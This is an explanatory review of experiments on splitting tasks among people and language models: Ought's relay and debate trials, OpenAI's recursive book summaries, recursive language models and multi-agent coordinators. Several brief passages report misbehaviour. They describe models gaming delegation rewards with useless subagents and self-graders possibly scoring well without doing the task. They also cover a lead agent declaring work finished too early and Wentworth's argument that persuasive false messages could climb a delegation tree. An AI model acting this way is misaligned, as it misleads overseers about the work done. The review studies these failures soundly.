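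The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. Ought counted 281 turns at the time, an average of about 70 minutes of work per problem, but the turns were unevenly spread and 15 problems got fewer than five. Many of the failures therefore came after less work than a single person might have needed, so the 10% success rate is a poor measure of how much splitting up the work hurts performance.

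The longest relay had 41 players and failed because a line of code set the first digit of a number incorrectly. The program had become too large for anyone to find the mistake in ten minutes. Another problem counted as unsolved even though the answer after 13 turns was off by only about one part in a hundred million.

One player recalled opening a ten-page document that recorded everything others had tried but gave no clear next step. Sometimes reading it took the whole turn. This player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a job that could be done without understanding the larger problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players began to label their notes to show which parts others could skip, and some spent their turns tidying up.

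Ought's relay was a form of iteration in which people worked in sequence. As expected, it was limited because all progress had to fit in notes the next worker could absorb. However, some workers couldn't have solved the problems in any amount of time, and most had little practice at working this way. Goldhaber, who led the project, concluded that it was not very informative about the larger question because he couldn't separate the effects of the problems, the teams and the software. Ought did not continue the relay.

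### Reading questions split into a tree

Ought tested recursion with its web app Mosaic. In late 2018, Ought held seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In most sessions, participants answered reading questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test, with 90 seconds for each workspace.

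Groups took at least one to two hours to answer a question that takes one person five to ten minutes, so they finished only a few of the questions they tried. Ought was confident that the groups could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice, and judged the method neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard. Ought also found that the 90-second limit made people frantic, which may have made the task harder than necessary, so it planned to limit each workspace to about 400 characters of reading and writing instead.

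To save time, Ought introduced "oracles", people with full information and no time limit who could answer any subquestion that the others could obviously have split up. This let the group spend its hour on the parts that were harder to split up. But because oracles answered some of the subquestions, a finished tree no longer showed that people with limited information and time could do the whole task.

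### Splitting the evaluation instead

In March 2019, Ought switched from having people produce answers in pieces to having them judge answers in pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that even moderately interesting tasks had needed enormous trees, and that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A judgement about which of two answers is better can also be used directly to train a model that cannot imitate people exactly.

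In the new trials, a judge had to decide what a music review said while reading no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, one of them honest and the other trying to get a wrong answer accepted. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and each pair of replies went to a new judge, who could ask further questions in the same way. Nobody could lie about what the text said or where a quotation came from.

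The trees still grew too large. One ran for over two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and never reached an answer. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest. Ought had hoped that good questioning strategies would emerge as people played, but the strategies they found tended to depend on the particular rules and on the music reviews. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably.

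Ought's next experiment, reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), was much smaller. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with quotations, or with smaller claims, each with its own quotations. Another expert added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge then saw one step, typically a few hundred characters, and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged every step, and the system accepted the claim only if every step passed.

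There were 2,722 judgements in total. These are the results with the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping at least 80% of accepted claims true:

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Single steps of a two-layer argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

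Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. The researchers also chose the settings after seeing the data, and other settings did worse. With one of them, the two-layer method accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. Judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and the second layer made no clear difference.

Eight of those nine false claims passed partly because judges did not notice that evidence was missing. One claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and its supporting quotations came from a review that calls the characters "kids" and "brats". Elsewhere the review mentions that one of them is a college graduate. The expert writing the rebuttal had to use short quotations and could not explain that "kids" and "brats" referred to immature adults.

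True claims often failed when the evidence was spread out. A reviewer may show admiration for a film over a whole paragraph without saying so in any one sentence. Ought expected larger trees and better rebuttals to help. Its staff had written both the claims and the arguments, and had looked for claims that suited two layers, so the results may not hold for other claims. The rule that every step must pass also suits arguments with about four steps better than very long ones, which may contain a flaw that isn't visible in any single step.

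A reader who had found no newer experiment of this kind asked whether this was Ought's last, and what that implied for the approach. Ought's later work on splitting tasks used language models.

### Novels in layers of summaries

The first large test with a trained language model came from OpenAI. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, although it could read only 2,048 tokens at a time and the books averaged over 100,000 words. A fixed program cut each book into passages, and the model summarised these, then summarised groups of summaries, until one remained:

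| Layer | Typical number of summaries | What the model summarised | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 200 | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
| Second | 20 | 10 to 13 summaries from the bottom layer | 192 tokens |
| Third | About 3 | Up to 8 summaries from the second layer | 384 tokens |
| Top | 1 | The summaries from the third layer | 384 tokens |

For continuity, the model also saw as many earlier summaries from the same layer as would fit. It trained on example summaries that people wrote and on their judgments of which of its two attempts was better. The program always split the task the same way, so nobody had to learn how to split it. Wu and colleagues also left out the final distillation, which would have trained a model to go straight from a book to its summary.

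"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" reports a test of models that summarize sections of a book and then summarize those summaries. The test used 40 popular books published in 2020. Two people read each book and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% received a 5, scores that some human summaries also received. On average, however, the model's summaries were much worse than those written by people, and they often read like lists of events. The final summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single step, because they contained the errors from every layer below.

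The design made supervision cheaper, since getting people to read whole books for each training example would have cost over 50 times as much. But this saving came from judging each summary only against the text the model had received, and above the bottom layer that text consisted of other summaries.

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he means for a dance. The model was given only that passage and mistakenly summarised it as a marriage proposal. One layer up, neither the model nor the person rating it would have the original scene, so a summary that repeated the mistake would count as accurate.

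Other losses happen without any mistake. The lower layers may leave out a clue in a mystery because it looks unimportant until the last chapter. A character's growing resentment may show in details that are each too small for a chapter summary. The second layer's summaries together contain at most 3,840 tokens, about 3% of the book, and nothing they omit can reach the layers above.

Wu and colleagues also had another model answer questions about stories using only the summaries. Its answers scored 21.0 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers when it used the summaries one level below the top, and 18.5 when it used only the final summary. Some loss is unsurprising because the lower-level summaries are together longer than the final one, but the difference shows that the last step discarded details that readers ask about.

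Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let people and models consult the book whenever the summaries were confusing or contradictory, which they thought might reduce the build-up of errors. They started with the simpler version because GPT-3 had a short context and consulting the book would have meant extra work for raters. A person inspecting the tree could trace an isolated fact back to its passage, but the model would have needed references to do so. References alone would not have corrected the error about the marriage proposal, because nothing in the summary gives a reader a reason to check it.

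Models can now read an entire novel at once, so they no longer need this tree to handle a book's length. Recursive language models, covered in the next section, handle longer material by keeping the text outside the prompt and letting the model return to it.

### Repairing a faulty step

In the book experiment the split stayed fixed even when it worked badly. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, describe how a developer at Ought would improve a split by looking for the step that fails. One of their tasks was to describe the placebo used in a medical trial, given the published paper. The work went roughly like this:

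1. The developer wrote a simple program with two steps. A language model found the most relevant section of the paper, and then described the placebo from that section.
2. The developer ran the program on papers for which people had already written correct answers.
3. For each wrong answer, the developer checked whether the model had picked the wrong section or had misread the right one.
4. The developer changed the step at fault, for example by rewording its prompt or splitting it again, and ran the program once more.

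A further split might be to first list every experiment in the paper and then ask about each one separately. To make such checks practical, Ought built a viewer called ICE. It records the inputs and outputs of every call, shows the calls as a tree, and lets the developer compare all calls of one kind. It can handle runs with thousands of calls.

On papers set aside for testing, accuracy rose from 25% to 65% on the placebo task, from 53% to 70% on a task about whether patients had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about language-processing papers. The lower figures are for simpler programs that split the tasks less. These large gains on real work show that credit assignment is manageable when a person can read every step and knows the right answer.

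Iterated amplification, however, is for tasks where nobody knows the right answer, and Reppert and colleagues always had the right answer. They hoped the repair process would eventually be automated. They also attribute most of their gains to helping the model use long documents, which newer models do better without help. In earlier research they cite, models got around 40% of questions wrong even after answering all the subquestions correctly.

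They expected that without better tools for this kind of work, training on final results would overtake supervision of each step. The concern was well founded, since developers have since trained reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers.

### How little the experiments say about references

Only the Mosaic trials let people use references while splitting up ordinary questions. Ought at first asked people not to expand too many references, then dropped this rule to make taking part simpler. Its account of the sessions doesn't compare groups with and without references, so we can't tell from the slowdown whether references helped.

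The other trials passed along text. Relay players shared one document and one program, judges saw quotations, and GPT-3 received summaries. In Ought's later work, the developer's program held the medical paper and selected passages to insert into the model's prompts. None of these experiments let a worker pass on a reference that pointed to another agent, or return to an earlier version of an agent. This period's experiments with people therefore provide almost no support for strong HCH's theoretical advantage over weak HCH.

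### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, takes results like these as evidence that people are generally bad at splitting up problems. He accepts that some problems split well, since production lines and competitive markets depend on it. But a scheme that relies on splitting for AI safety has to split all of the work, and one part that doesn't split well could spoil the result. He also notes that a group can always match one person by letting that person do everything, so the test is whether it can still do so when each member has only a small task.

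Wentworth's argument rests on ordinary organisations as well as experiments. Wei Dai replied that many of a company's problems come from people having different interests, whereas copies of H all want the same thing. HCH also has unlimited free labour, including for coordination. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups where about 20 people shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He thinks the harder problem is finding out who needs what and which piece of work helped.

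A participant in the discussion supported Wentworth with an example from a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted one another but spent hours each week negotiating rules about infection risk. They saved most of that time by letting everyone do as they liked and pay the house a fee in proportion to the risk. Wei Dai accepted that such information takes a lot of work to gather, but said that this alone needn't matter for a tree with free labour. Although he was also sceptical of HCH, he thought Wentworth had not explained why shared aims and unlimited labour would not solve the problems of real organisations.

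Wentworth's best answer is that persuasive messages could spread up the tree. Suppose a helper deep in the tree ignores its question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, with a compelling argument attached. Its caller may pass the message on. A huge tree would produce many such messages, and those that reached the top would be the ones people felt most compelled to repeat, whether or not they were true. This could happen even if no one had bad intentions. One reader suggested that experiments could check many of the subquestions and so keep false messages from spreading. Another proposed devoting 90% or more of the work to incentives and oversight, but Wentworth objected that the people in the tree would have to do that work too, and that it seemed about as hard as aligning AI.

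The trials support him less than the argument about persuasion does. Christiano and colleagues require only that several copies with H's help do better than one copy alone, even if the process is wasteful. The relay should therefore be compared with one player working for ten minutes, not for an hour and a half. By that standard, the four solved problems count slightly in favour of amplification, since a single turn would rarely have been enough, though nobody measured how often.

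A defender of the approach said he had never expected a few people without automation to solve hard textbook exercises this way, and doubted that Ought had either. Ought had planned from early on for much larger trees, in which cached decisions and trained models would handle most of the work. He added that Ought tended to choose experiments whose success would support a case for safety, rather than ones whose failure would show that splitting tasks doesn't work. This is a fair defence of the research, but it also means that the failures could not have been strong evidence against the idea. His critic had already observed that, on this view, amplification might work even if no group of people could ever demonstrate it.

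## Language models that call copies of themselves

Ought expected trained models to take over most of the splitting, and language models can now do all of it. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system in which a model writes code that searches a long text, cuts it into pieces and calls a model on the pieces it needs. This recursive language model, or RLM, combines delegation with references, which the earlier experiments hardly tested. A model plays the part of H, and no person is involved. The RLM's designers wanted to handle long inputs, not to supervise work that people can't judge. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and its accuracy falls as the prompt grows.

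### The prompt as a variable

An RLM works in a loop:

1. The system stores the user's whole prompt as a variable in a Python programming environment.
2. The main model, called the root, receives only a short description of the variable, such as its length and opening words.
3. The root writes code, which can print part of the text, search it, or send slices of it to another model.
4. The environment runs the code and keeps the results in variables. The root sees only the beginning of whatever the code prints.
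5. The root writes more code, and continues until it returns an answer, either by typing it out or by naming a variable that contains it.

Because the calls happen inside the code, a loop of a few lines can send out thousands of slices, whereas a model that has to write out each request can manage only a few. The root can also return more text than it could write by naming a variable as its answer. In one run, the answer was a list of 10,731 pairs of user numbers.

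Models were already starting copies of themselves in 2024. In *THREAD*, Schroeder, Morgan and colleagues (2024) let a model start child threads, which solved simpler parts of the problem and returned only the text that the parent needed. *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) describes programming environments that start child environments, which share no variables with the parent and exchange only arguments and answers with it. The RLM's new step is to keep the user's prompt outside the model. According to Zhang and colleagues, systems such as THREAD could split up tasks but couldn't take inputs longer than the model's limit.

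### One query, step by step

In one published run, GPT-5 was asked who won the beauty pageant at the thirteenth anniversary of a town festival named after a vegetable stew with a salty condiment. It had to search 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens, about 30 times as much as it can read at once. It sent its subquestions to GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, so it wasn't strictly calling copies of itself.

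1. GPT-5 wrote a keyword search. Some keywords, such as "festival" and "beauty pageant", came from the question or followed from it. Others, such as "dinengdeng", a Filipino stew, and "Agoo", a town in the Philippines, did not. The search took 0.16 seconds and printed the text around each match.
2. One match looked promising, so GPT-5 sent that passage to GPT-5-mini and asked for anything relevant. The reply named Maria Dalmacio as the likely winner, and the code stored it in a variable called answer6.
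3. GPT-5 made two more calls to check. The first helper reread the article and returned one line with the year, a confirmation that it was the thirteenth, the name of the pageant and the winner's full name, Maria Camille Dalmacio. The second helper received only that line and removed the middle name. GPT-5 then returned "Maria Dalmacio", which was correct.

The run cost $0.079. Code searched the documents, and the models read only some short passages and one article. The last helper was in a similar position to Ought's worker who adds three numbers without knowing that they are part of a multiplication problem.

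Much of the answer also came from GPT-5's general knowledge, since the model had guessed the dish and the town before reading any of the documents. The check in the third step used the same article, so it could reveal a misreading but not a mistake in the article itself.

### Scores, costs and depth

Zhang and colleagues tested RLMs at several recursion depths. At depth 0 the root can write code but can't call another model. At depth 1 it can call an ordinary model, and at greater depths it can start another RLM with its own programming environment. These are the scores out of 100 with GPT-5 as the root:

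| Task | Input in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Average cost at depth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA: questions about a code repository | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 | $0.11 |
| BrowseComp-Plus: questions that need several of 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 | $0.99 |
| OOLONG: sorting entries by meaning and comparing the totals | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 | $0.43 |
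| OOLONG-Pairs: listing all pairs of users that fit a description | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 | $0.33 |

On the first two tasks, nearly all the improvement comes from keeping the text in a variable, because the improvement is already present at depth 0. OpenCode, a coding agent, scored 94.0 on BrowseComp-Plus when the text was in a file. Delegation makes more difference on OOLONG, where the system has to classify about 3,000 questions by whether the answer is a person, a place, a number or something else. Code can't do this reliably, so the root at depth 0 has to fall back on keywords.

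The benefit of going deeper than one layer is clear only on OOLONG-Pairs, which has 20 questions. CodeQA has 50, so the rise from 62 to 66 and the fall to 58 each reflect a difference of only a few questions. With Qwen3-Coder, an open model, a second layer raised the score on BrowseComp-Plus from 44.7 to 68.0 but lowered it on OOLONG from 48.0 to 26.0. Zhang and colleagues attribute the falls to syntax errors in the model's code, which become more common when the helpers write code too.

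Costs vary a lot between runs. The median RLM run was cheaper than the median run of GPT-5 alone, but a few runs where the model had difficulty finding an answer raised the average. Qwen3-Coder needed an extra instruction to limit its calls, since it otherwise made thousands for simple tasks.

### Attempts to reproduce the results

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated some of these tests with two other open models and found that recursion often hurt:

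| Model and task | Model alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, finding one hidden phrase | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Kimi K2, finding one hidden phrase | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

Each score comes from a single run on 20 questions, so the drop from 85 to 70 is a difference of only three questions. DeepSeek's score of zero is also misleading because, by Wang's account, the model had found the answers but wrote long explanations instead of using the required format. Its gain to 42.1 may therefore have little to do with reading long texts. The evidence of delays is stronger, since finding the hidden phrase took DeepSeek 3.6 seconds alone and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. In one of its failures at that depth, the text contained invented "magic numbers", but DeepSeek returned the magic numbers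 of nuclear physics.

Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple (2026) found a similar pattern when they reran the RLM in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*. With GPT-5, it scored higher without helpers on CodeQA (65.2 against 59.5) and BrowseComp-Plus (89.7 against 86.0), but slightly lower on OOLONG. With Qwen3-Coder, it scored higher with helpers on all three. On inputs under 131,000 tokens, the RLM often did worse than the model alone.

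The Apple team's alternative makes eight attempts at each question and keeps those that agree with the most common answer. It then chooses among these using the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning. Without helpers, this raised GPT-5's scores to 74.1 on CodeQA, 94.6 on BrowseComp-Plus and 60.7 on OOLONG. With helpers, it scored 65.5 on OOLONG. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that recursion is not the main source of the RLM's gains. The original study's depth-0 scores support this conclusion for search tasks. But the Apple team's method makes eight attempts to the RLM's one, so part of its lead comes from voting, which would also help a recursive system.

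Theory also gives a reason to expect little from one or two extra layers. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, study a model that calls itself with text and gets text back, as in weak HCH. They prove that if each call can hold S tokens, unlimited depth lets the model solve every problem that takes time exponential in S. The proof is similar to the one showing that weak HCH accesses EXP. With a fixed number of layers, the model can do no more than one that works in a single context and summarises as it goes. The large theoretical gain therefore needs very deep recursion, and the RLM tests stopped at three layers. The proof also assumes that the input fits into each call, a limit that the RLM avoids by storing the input in a variable.

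### Training a model to delegate

In most of these tests, the models had only instructions to guide how they delegated, and those instructions greatly affected their scores. On LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7 alone and 50.6 as an RLM. Its score rose to 65.6 when Zhang and colleagues added a page of advice on how to divide the problems, check each answer and pass it on, which meant that people had done some of the splitting in advance. On the mathematical problems, the RLM without this advice scored 5.6, far below the model's 26.0 alone.

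Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, instead trained a model to delegate by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The same model works at every point of the tree, and each agent's reward is

R = s + λ × (the average of s over the agent's own subagents),

where s is the agent's success at its own task, from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the bonus for delegating well. If λ is 0.4 and an agent succeeds along with three of its four subagents, its reward is 1.3. A program determines s where it can, and otherwise GPT-5-mini judges it.

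The average in this formula matters. When Gandhi and colleagues instead gave a bonus for the number of successful subagents, an agent could earn four extra points from ten trivial subtasks. The model learned to launch many easy, unnecessary subagents, and its success rate fell sharply after 40 training steps.

With the right reward, deep recursion worked well in a crafting game, where making an item requires parts that may also have to be made. On problems harder than any in training, the recursive model succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 20% for a model trained to work alone, even though both had room for the whole task. The recursive model delegated up to ten levels deep, although it had gone no deeper than six in training. This is the clearest evidence so far that models can use many levels of delegation, but the game suits recursion unusually well because each recipe shows how to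 split the task.

The gains were smaller on other tasks. On 50 web research questions, the recursive model answered 40% correctly, compared with 24% for the single model, but took about 18 times as long on the questions that both solved. On role-playing game transcripts that were too long for the training window, the recursive model scored 0.32, compared with 0.20 for the single model, and nearly all its successful runs used only one layer of helpers.

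Judging every subtask takes substantial resources, and knowing whether a subtask succeeded doesn't show whether it was worth setting. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) have the parent write a weighted list of criteria before its helper starts. The same model later scores the helper's work against that list. To train the model to write useful criteria, the researchers ran several attempts at the same subtask, used a program or an outside judge to identify the successes, and rewarded criteria that ranked them above the failures. They also rewarded the model for delegating a large share of the work in a tree of calls that succeeded.

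In a text game that requires agents to coordinate, this raised the success rate to 65%, from 52% with the method of Gandhi and colleagues, and used about a quarter as many calls to the outside judge. Criteria from a model not trained to write them gave only 51%. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that writes and applies its own criteria could learn to score well without doing the task. They guard against this through the comparison with verified outcomes, which requires outcomes that can be verified.

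Training only the root can also help. The first RLM study trained a small model on about 1,000 runs by a much larger one, which improved its scores by a median of 28%. OpenAI's 2018 experiment similarly trained a second model to imitate how H splits questions, but in the RLM study a language model provided the examples. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) extended this approach with RLM-27B. Training raised its average score on eight long tasks from 46.1 to 58.5 and cut the number of steps to about a third. Some of the training used fake helpers with prepared answers, because the root was the part that needed practice.

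Their explanation is that a good split gives every call a familiar kind of input even when the whole task is new. But the splits came from Claude Opus 5.5, which studied separate examples for each benchmark and worked out a way to divide the task. RLM-27B then learned from runs that followed this plan.

In a further test, RLM-27B had to solve chains of four tasks, each of which unlocked the next. It solved individual tasks 97.5% of the time, so it would have completed about 90% of the chains if combining the tasks had not hurt its performance. It completed 55.2% when it worked through all four tasks in one context, and 47.2% when the researchers only suggested recursion. After it was trained to solve one task and pass the rest to a fresh RLM, using recursion to simulate workers in sequence, it completed 77.5%.

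### How the systems compare with HCH

The features of these systems have fairly close counterparts in the amplification schemes:

| Feature | Counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt or result in a variable | A reference to data | Code can overwrite the variable |
| A call to an ordinary model | One layer of weak HCH | A model, not a person, asks the question |
| A call that starts another RLM | Further layers of HCH, with references to data | Each layer has its own programming environment |
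| A subagent that its caller can resume | An agent reference in strong HCH | The helpers in an RLM stop after one reply |
| Code that joins the replies | H's work of combining answers | No agent has to read what the code joins |
| Limits on depth and on the number of steps | A budget | The caller doesn't hand over a share of its own |

An RLM at depth 1 therefore combines features of strong and weak HCH. The root can handle text it hasn't read, as in strong HCH, but each helper has to read everything it receives. At greater depths, a helper gets its text as a variable and can read it a little at a time. An RLM has no references to agents, so every follow-up question goes to a new helper, as in weak HCH.

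Overwriting a variable loses the protection of immutable data. This matters less when a single root controls the environment than when many agents write to it, but a reviewer still has to read the code to know what a variable contained at each step.

The training also differs. Distillation replaces the tree with a single call, while the methods above teach a model to run the tree better. Most of these methods also start from a correct final answer, whereas in iterated amplification H decides what counts as a good answer at every step. Gandhi et al. and Lyu et al. do reward individual subtasks, but they use programs and models to judge them.

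### Checking a finished run

An RLM leaves a record of its code, its calls and their replies, which is more than a model gives when it answers directly. One failed run with Qwen3-Coder shows how useful this record could be. The model received 787 questions from numbered users and had to list every pair of users who had both asked for an abbreviation or an explanation of a concept. It had helpers sort the questions in batches of 100. Code then found 131 users who qualified and produced all 8,515 pairs in a fraction of a second.

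The answer was now in a variable, but the model didn't return it. It kept checking, rebuilt the list several times with new calls, and finally typed out a different answer, which was wrong. The run cost $1.12. A reviewer could have caught the error without knowing the right answer, by comparing what the model returned with the list in the variable.

The sorting is harder to check, because somebody has to read the questions. A sorting mistake would also grow as the code combined the results. If a helper wrongly added one user to the group, the loop would pair that user with all the others and add over a hundred false pairs.

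Giving the model less freedom can make runs easier to check. In *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, Roy and Ji (2026) replace the root's own code with a small set of operations that they verified in advance, and call the model only on pieces of limited size. Their system is certain to stop, and the amount of computation it uses has a known upper bound. It beat the standard RLM in 29 of 36 comparisons. A reviewer could check the operations once instead of reading new code for every run. But this works only for tasks that those operations can split, and it does not show whether the model's answers on the small pieces are right.

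All these studies measure success on tasks that researchers can score with an answer key, a program or another model. They show that delegation and references can extend what a model can do, especially with very long inputs. They don't test whether a person who doesn't know the answer could use the record to tell a good run from a bad one, which is what iterated amplification would need. The amount of reading would also be a problem. Qwen3-Coder's correct runs on OOLONG used about 500 calls on average, so at one minute per call, checking a single answer would take more than eight hours.

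## One coordinator compared with recursive delegation

A second layer of helpers added little to recursive language models on most tasks, and many companies that build AI agents use only one layer. In a one-layer design, a coordinator splits the task, starts a worker for each part, reads the workers' reports and writes the answer, and the workers don't delegate further. All the decisions about how to split the task are in one record, which is easier for a person to review than a deep tree. The size of task this design can handle depends on how much the coordinator can read.

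### How much one layer can cover

Suppose that every agent can read C tokens and every report is r tokens long. The coordinator can read C/r reports, and each worker can read C tokens of the original material, so the team covers

C × (C/r) = C²/r tokens.

If C is 100,000 tokens and r is 1,000, the coordinator can use 100 workers, which together cover 10 million tokens. Reports of this length are realistic. According to OCDevel, Anthropic describes subagents that read tens of thousands of tokens and often return a summary of one or two thousand.

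If each worker instead coordinates 100 workers of its own, the team covers a billion tokens. With d layers of delegation, the total is C × (C/r)ᵈ:

| Design | What the top agent reads | Original material covered | Original tokens for each token the top agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | The material itself | 100,000 tokens | 1 |
| One layer | 100 reports | 10 million tokens | 100 |
| Two layers | 100 reports on other reports | 1 billion tokens | 10,000 |

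The second layer adds little reading. The 100 agents in the middle read 10 million tokens of reports, which is 1% of the billion tokens that the workers read. The main drawback is that these agents leave out information, since each one reads 100 reports and passes on a single report as long as one of them.

These figures are upper limits because the coordinator also needs room for its own instructions and reasoning. If it writes 200 tokens of instructions for each worker, it has room for only 83 workers. It can handle more by working in batches, taking notes on each batch of reports and then clearing the reports from its context, but everything it has learned must fit in the notes. A larger context window helps more, because coverage grows with the square of C. With a window of a million tokens, one layer could cover a billion tokens, so longer windows weaken the case for more layers when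 the only problem is the length of the material.

References let the coordinator keep track of more items. At 20 tokens each, 5,000 references fit into a 100,000-token context window. The coordinator can record which items are finished and pass any of them to another worker, but it can't judge their quality without opening them. If judging an item requires reading 1,000 tokens, 100 items fill the window. The coordinator can ask other agents to judge the items and return only "accept" or "reject", but it then has to trust their judgement.

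### Coordinators in use

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the Research feature of its assistant, Claude. A lead agent plans the work and saves the plan outside its context, because the system cuts off the context beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts subagents, typically three to five at a time, which search separately and return their findings. The lead agent can start more if something is missing. Finally, another agent searches the documents for passages that support the report's claims.

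On an internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team found them by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

The team also used far more tokens. Anthropic's agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from using more tokens, and the comparison doesn't show how well a single agent would do with the same number.

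The lead agent also needed to write clear instructions. When it asked subagents to "research the semiconductor shortage", one studied the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's research on 2025 supply chains. Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query. Anthropic added rules to the prompt, such as using one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls to find a simple fact and more than ten subagents for complex research. These rules partly serve as a budget, but people set them in advance.

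Subagents in this system can save a report, chart or program to a file and return only a reference to it. The coordinator then doesn't have to copy the work, and no detail gets lost in passing it between agents. In 2025, however, the subagents couldn't coordinate with one another, and the coordinator couldn't redirect them while they were working. One slow subagent could hold up the whole system.

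Anthropic relied on prompts to teach its coordinator to delegate, whereas the Chinese company Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), its technical report on the model of that name, describes a coordinator that creates subagents as it needs them. Its reward during training was

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf.

Here r_perf scores the final result. The term r_parallel rewards the coordinator for starting subagents, because otherwise it tended to do everything itself. But r_parallel alone would encourage it to start many useless subagents, so r_finish rewards completed subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end the reward depended only on the final result.

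Moonshot also limited the number of "critical steps", which counts only the slowest subagent in each parallel group. Suppose the coordinator takes one step to start ten subagents, nine of which take 5 steps each and one of which takes 20. That makes 1 + 20 = 21 critical steps, although the agents take 66 steps in total. This measure encourages the coordinator to divide work evenly, but it doesn't penalise extra work that runs in parallel.

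With the swarm, Kimi K2.5's score rose from 60.6% to 78.4% on BrowseComp and from 72.7% to 79.0% on WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts. On WideSearch, it also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. But in the same report, a single agent that discarded its accumulated history when its context filled up scored 74.9% on BrowseComp, so most of the swarm's advantage there may come from keeping each context short, which one agent can also do.

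Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* describes a later version with up to 300 subagents and over 4,000 tool calls per task. If each of 300 subagents returned 1,000 tokens, the coordinator would have to read 300,000 tokens, so a swarm of this size needs shorter reports, batching, or a larger context window than in the example above.

Some current products also allow more than one layer of delegation. According to the documentation for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, subagents can start their own subagents up to a depth limit. A subagent normally returns only a summary, but it can also receive follow-up messages and resume work, much like an agent that H holds a reference to in strong HCH.

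### A coordinator with too many jobs

A project at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, moved from one coordinator to recursive delegation. Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes how he used large numbers of agents to write a web browser. He tried several designs:

1. Equal agents chose their own tasks and recorded them in a shared file. They often forgot to release the file after locking it, so 20 agents got as much done as one to three would have. They also avoided difficult tasks.
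2. A planner wrote a complete plan, and a lead agent carried it out with the help of workers. The slowest worker held everyone up, and the plan could not adapt to new problems.
3. A single lead agent planned and directed the work continuously. It sometimes stopped for no reason, did the workers' jobs itself or declared the project finished too early.
4. A main planner divided the project among subplanners, which could divide their own parts further. Workers wrote the code and reported back to whichever planner had set the task.

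The last design ran for a week without human help and reached about 1,000 code changes an hour. Workers' reports included concerns and unexpected findings as well as results, and planners could respond with new tasks.

Lin thinks the lead agent in the third design was overwhelmed because it had to plan, explore, assign tasks, review code, combine changes and decide when the work was finished. This explanation is plausible, but the fourth design also stopped planners from writing code, so the improvement may have come partly from giving each agent fewer jobs. Lin's project was exploratory research, not a controlled experiment, and he changed several things at once.

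*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) quotes Cursor's description of a project in which agents wrote over a million lines of code and trillions of tokens. Taken literally, this is on the order of a million tokens per line.

### Controlled comparisons

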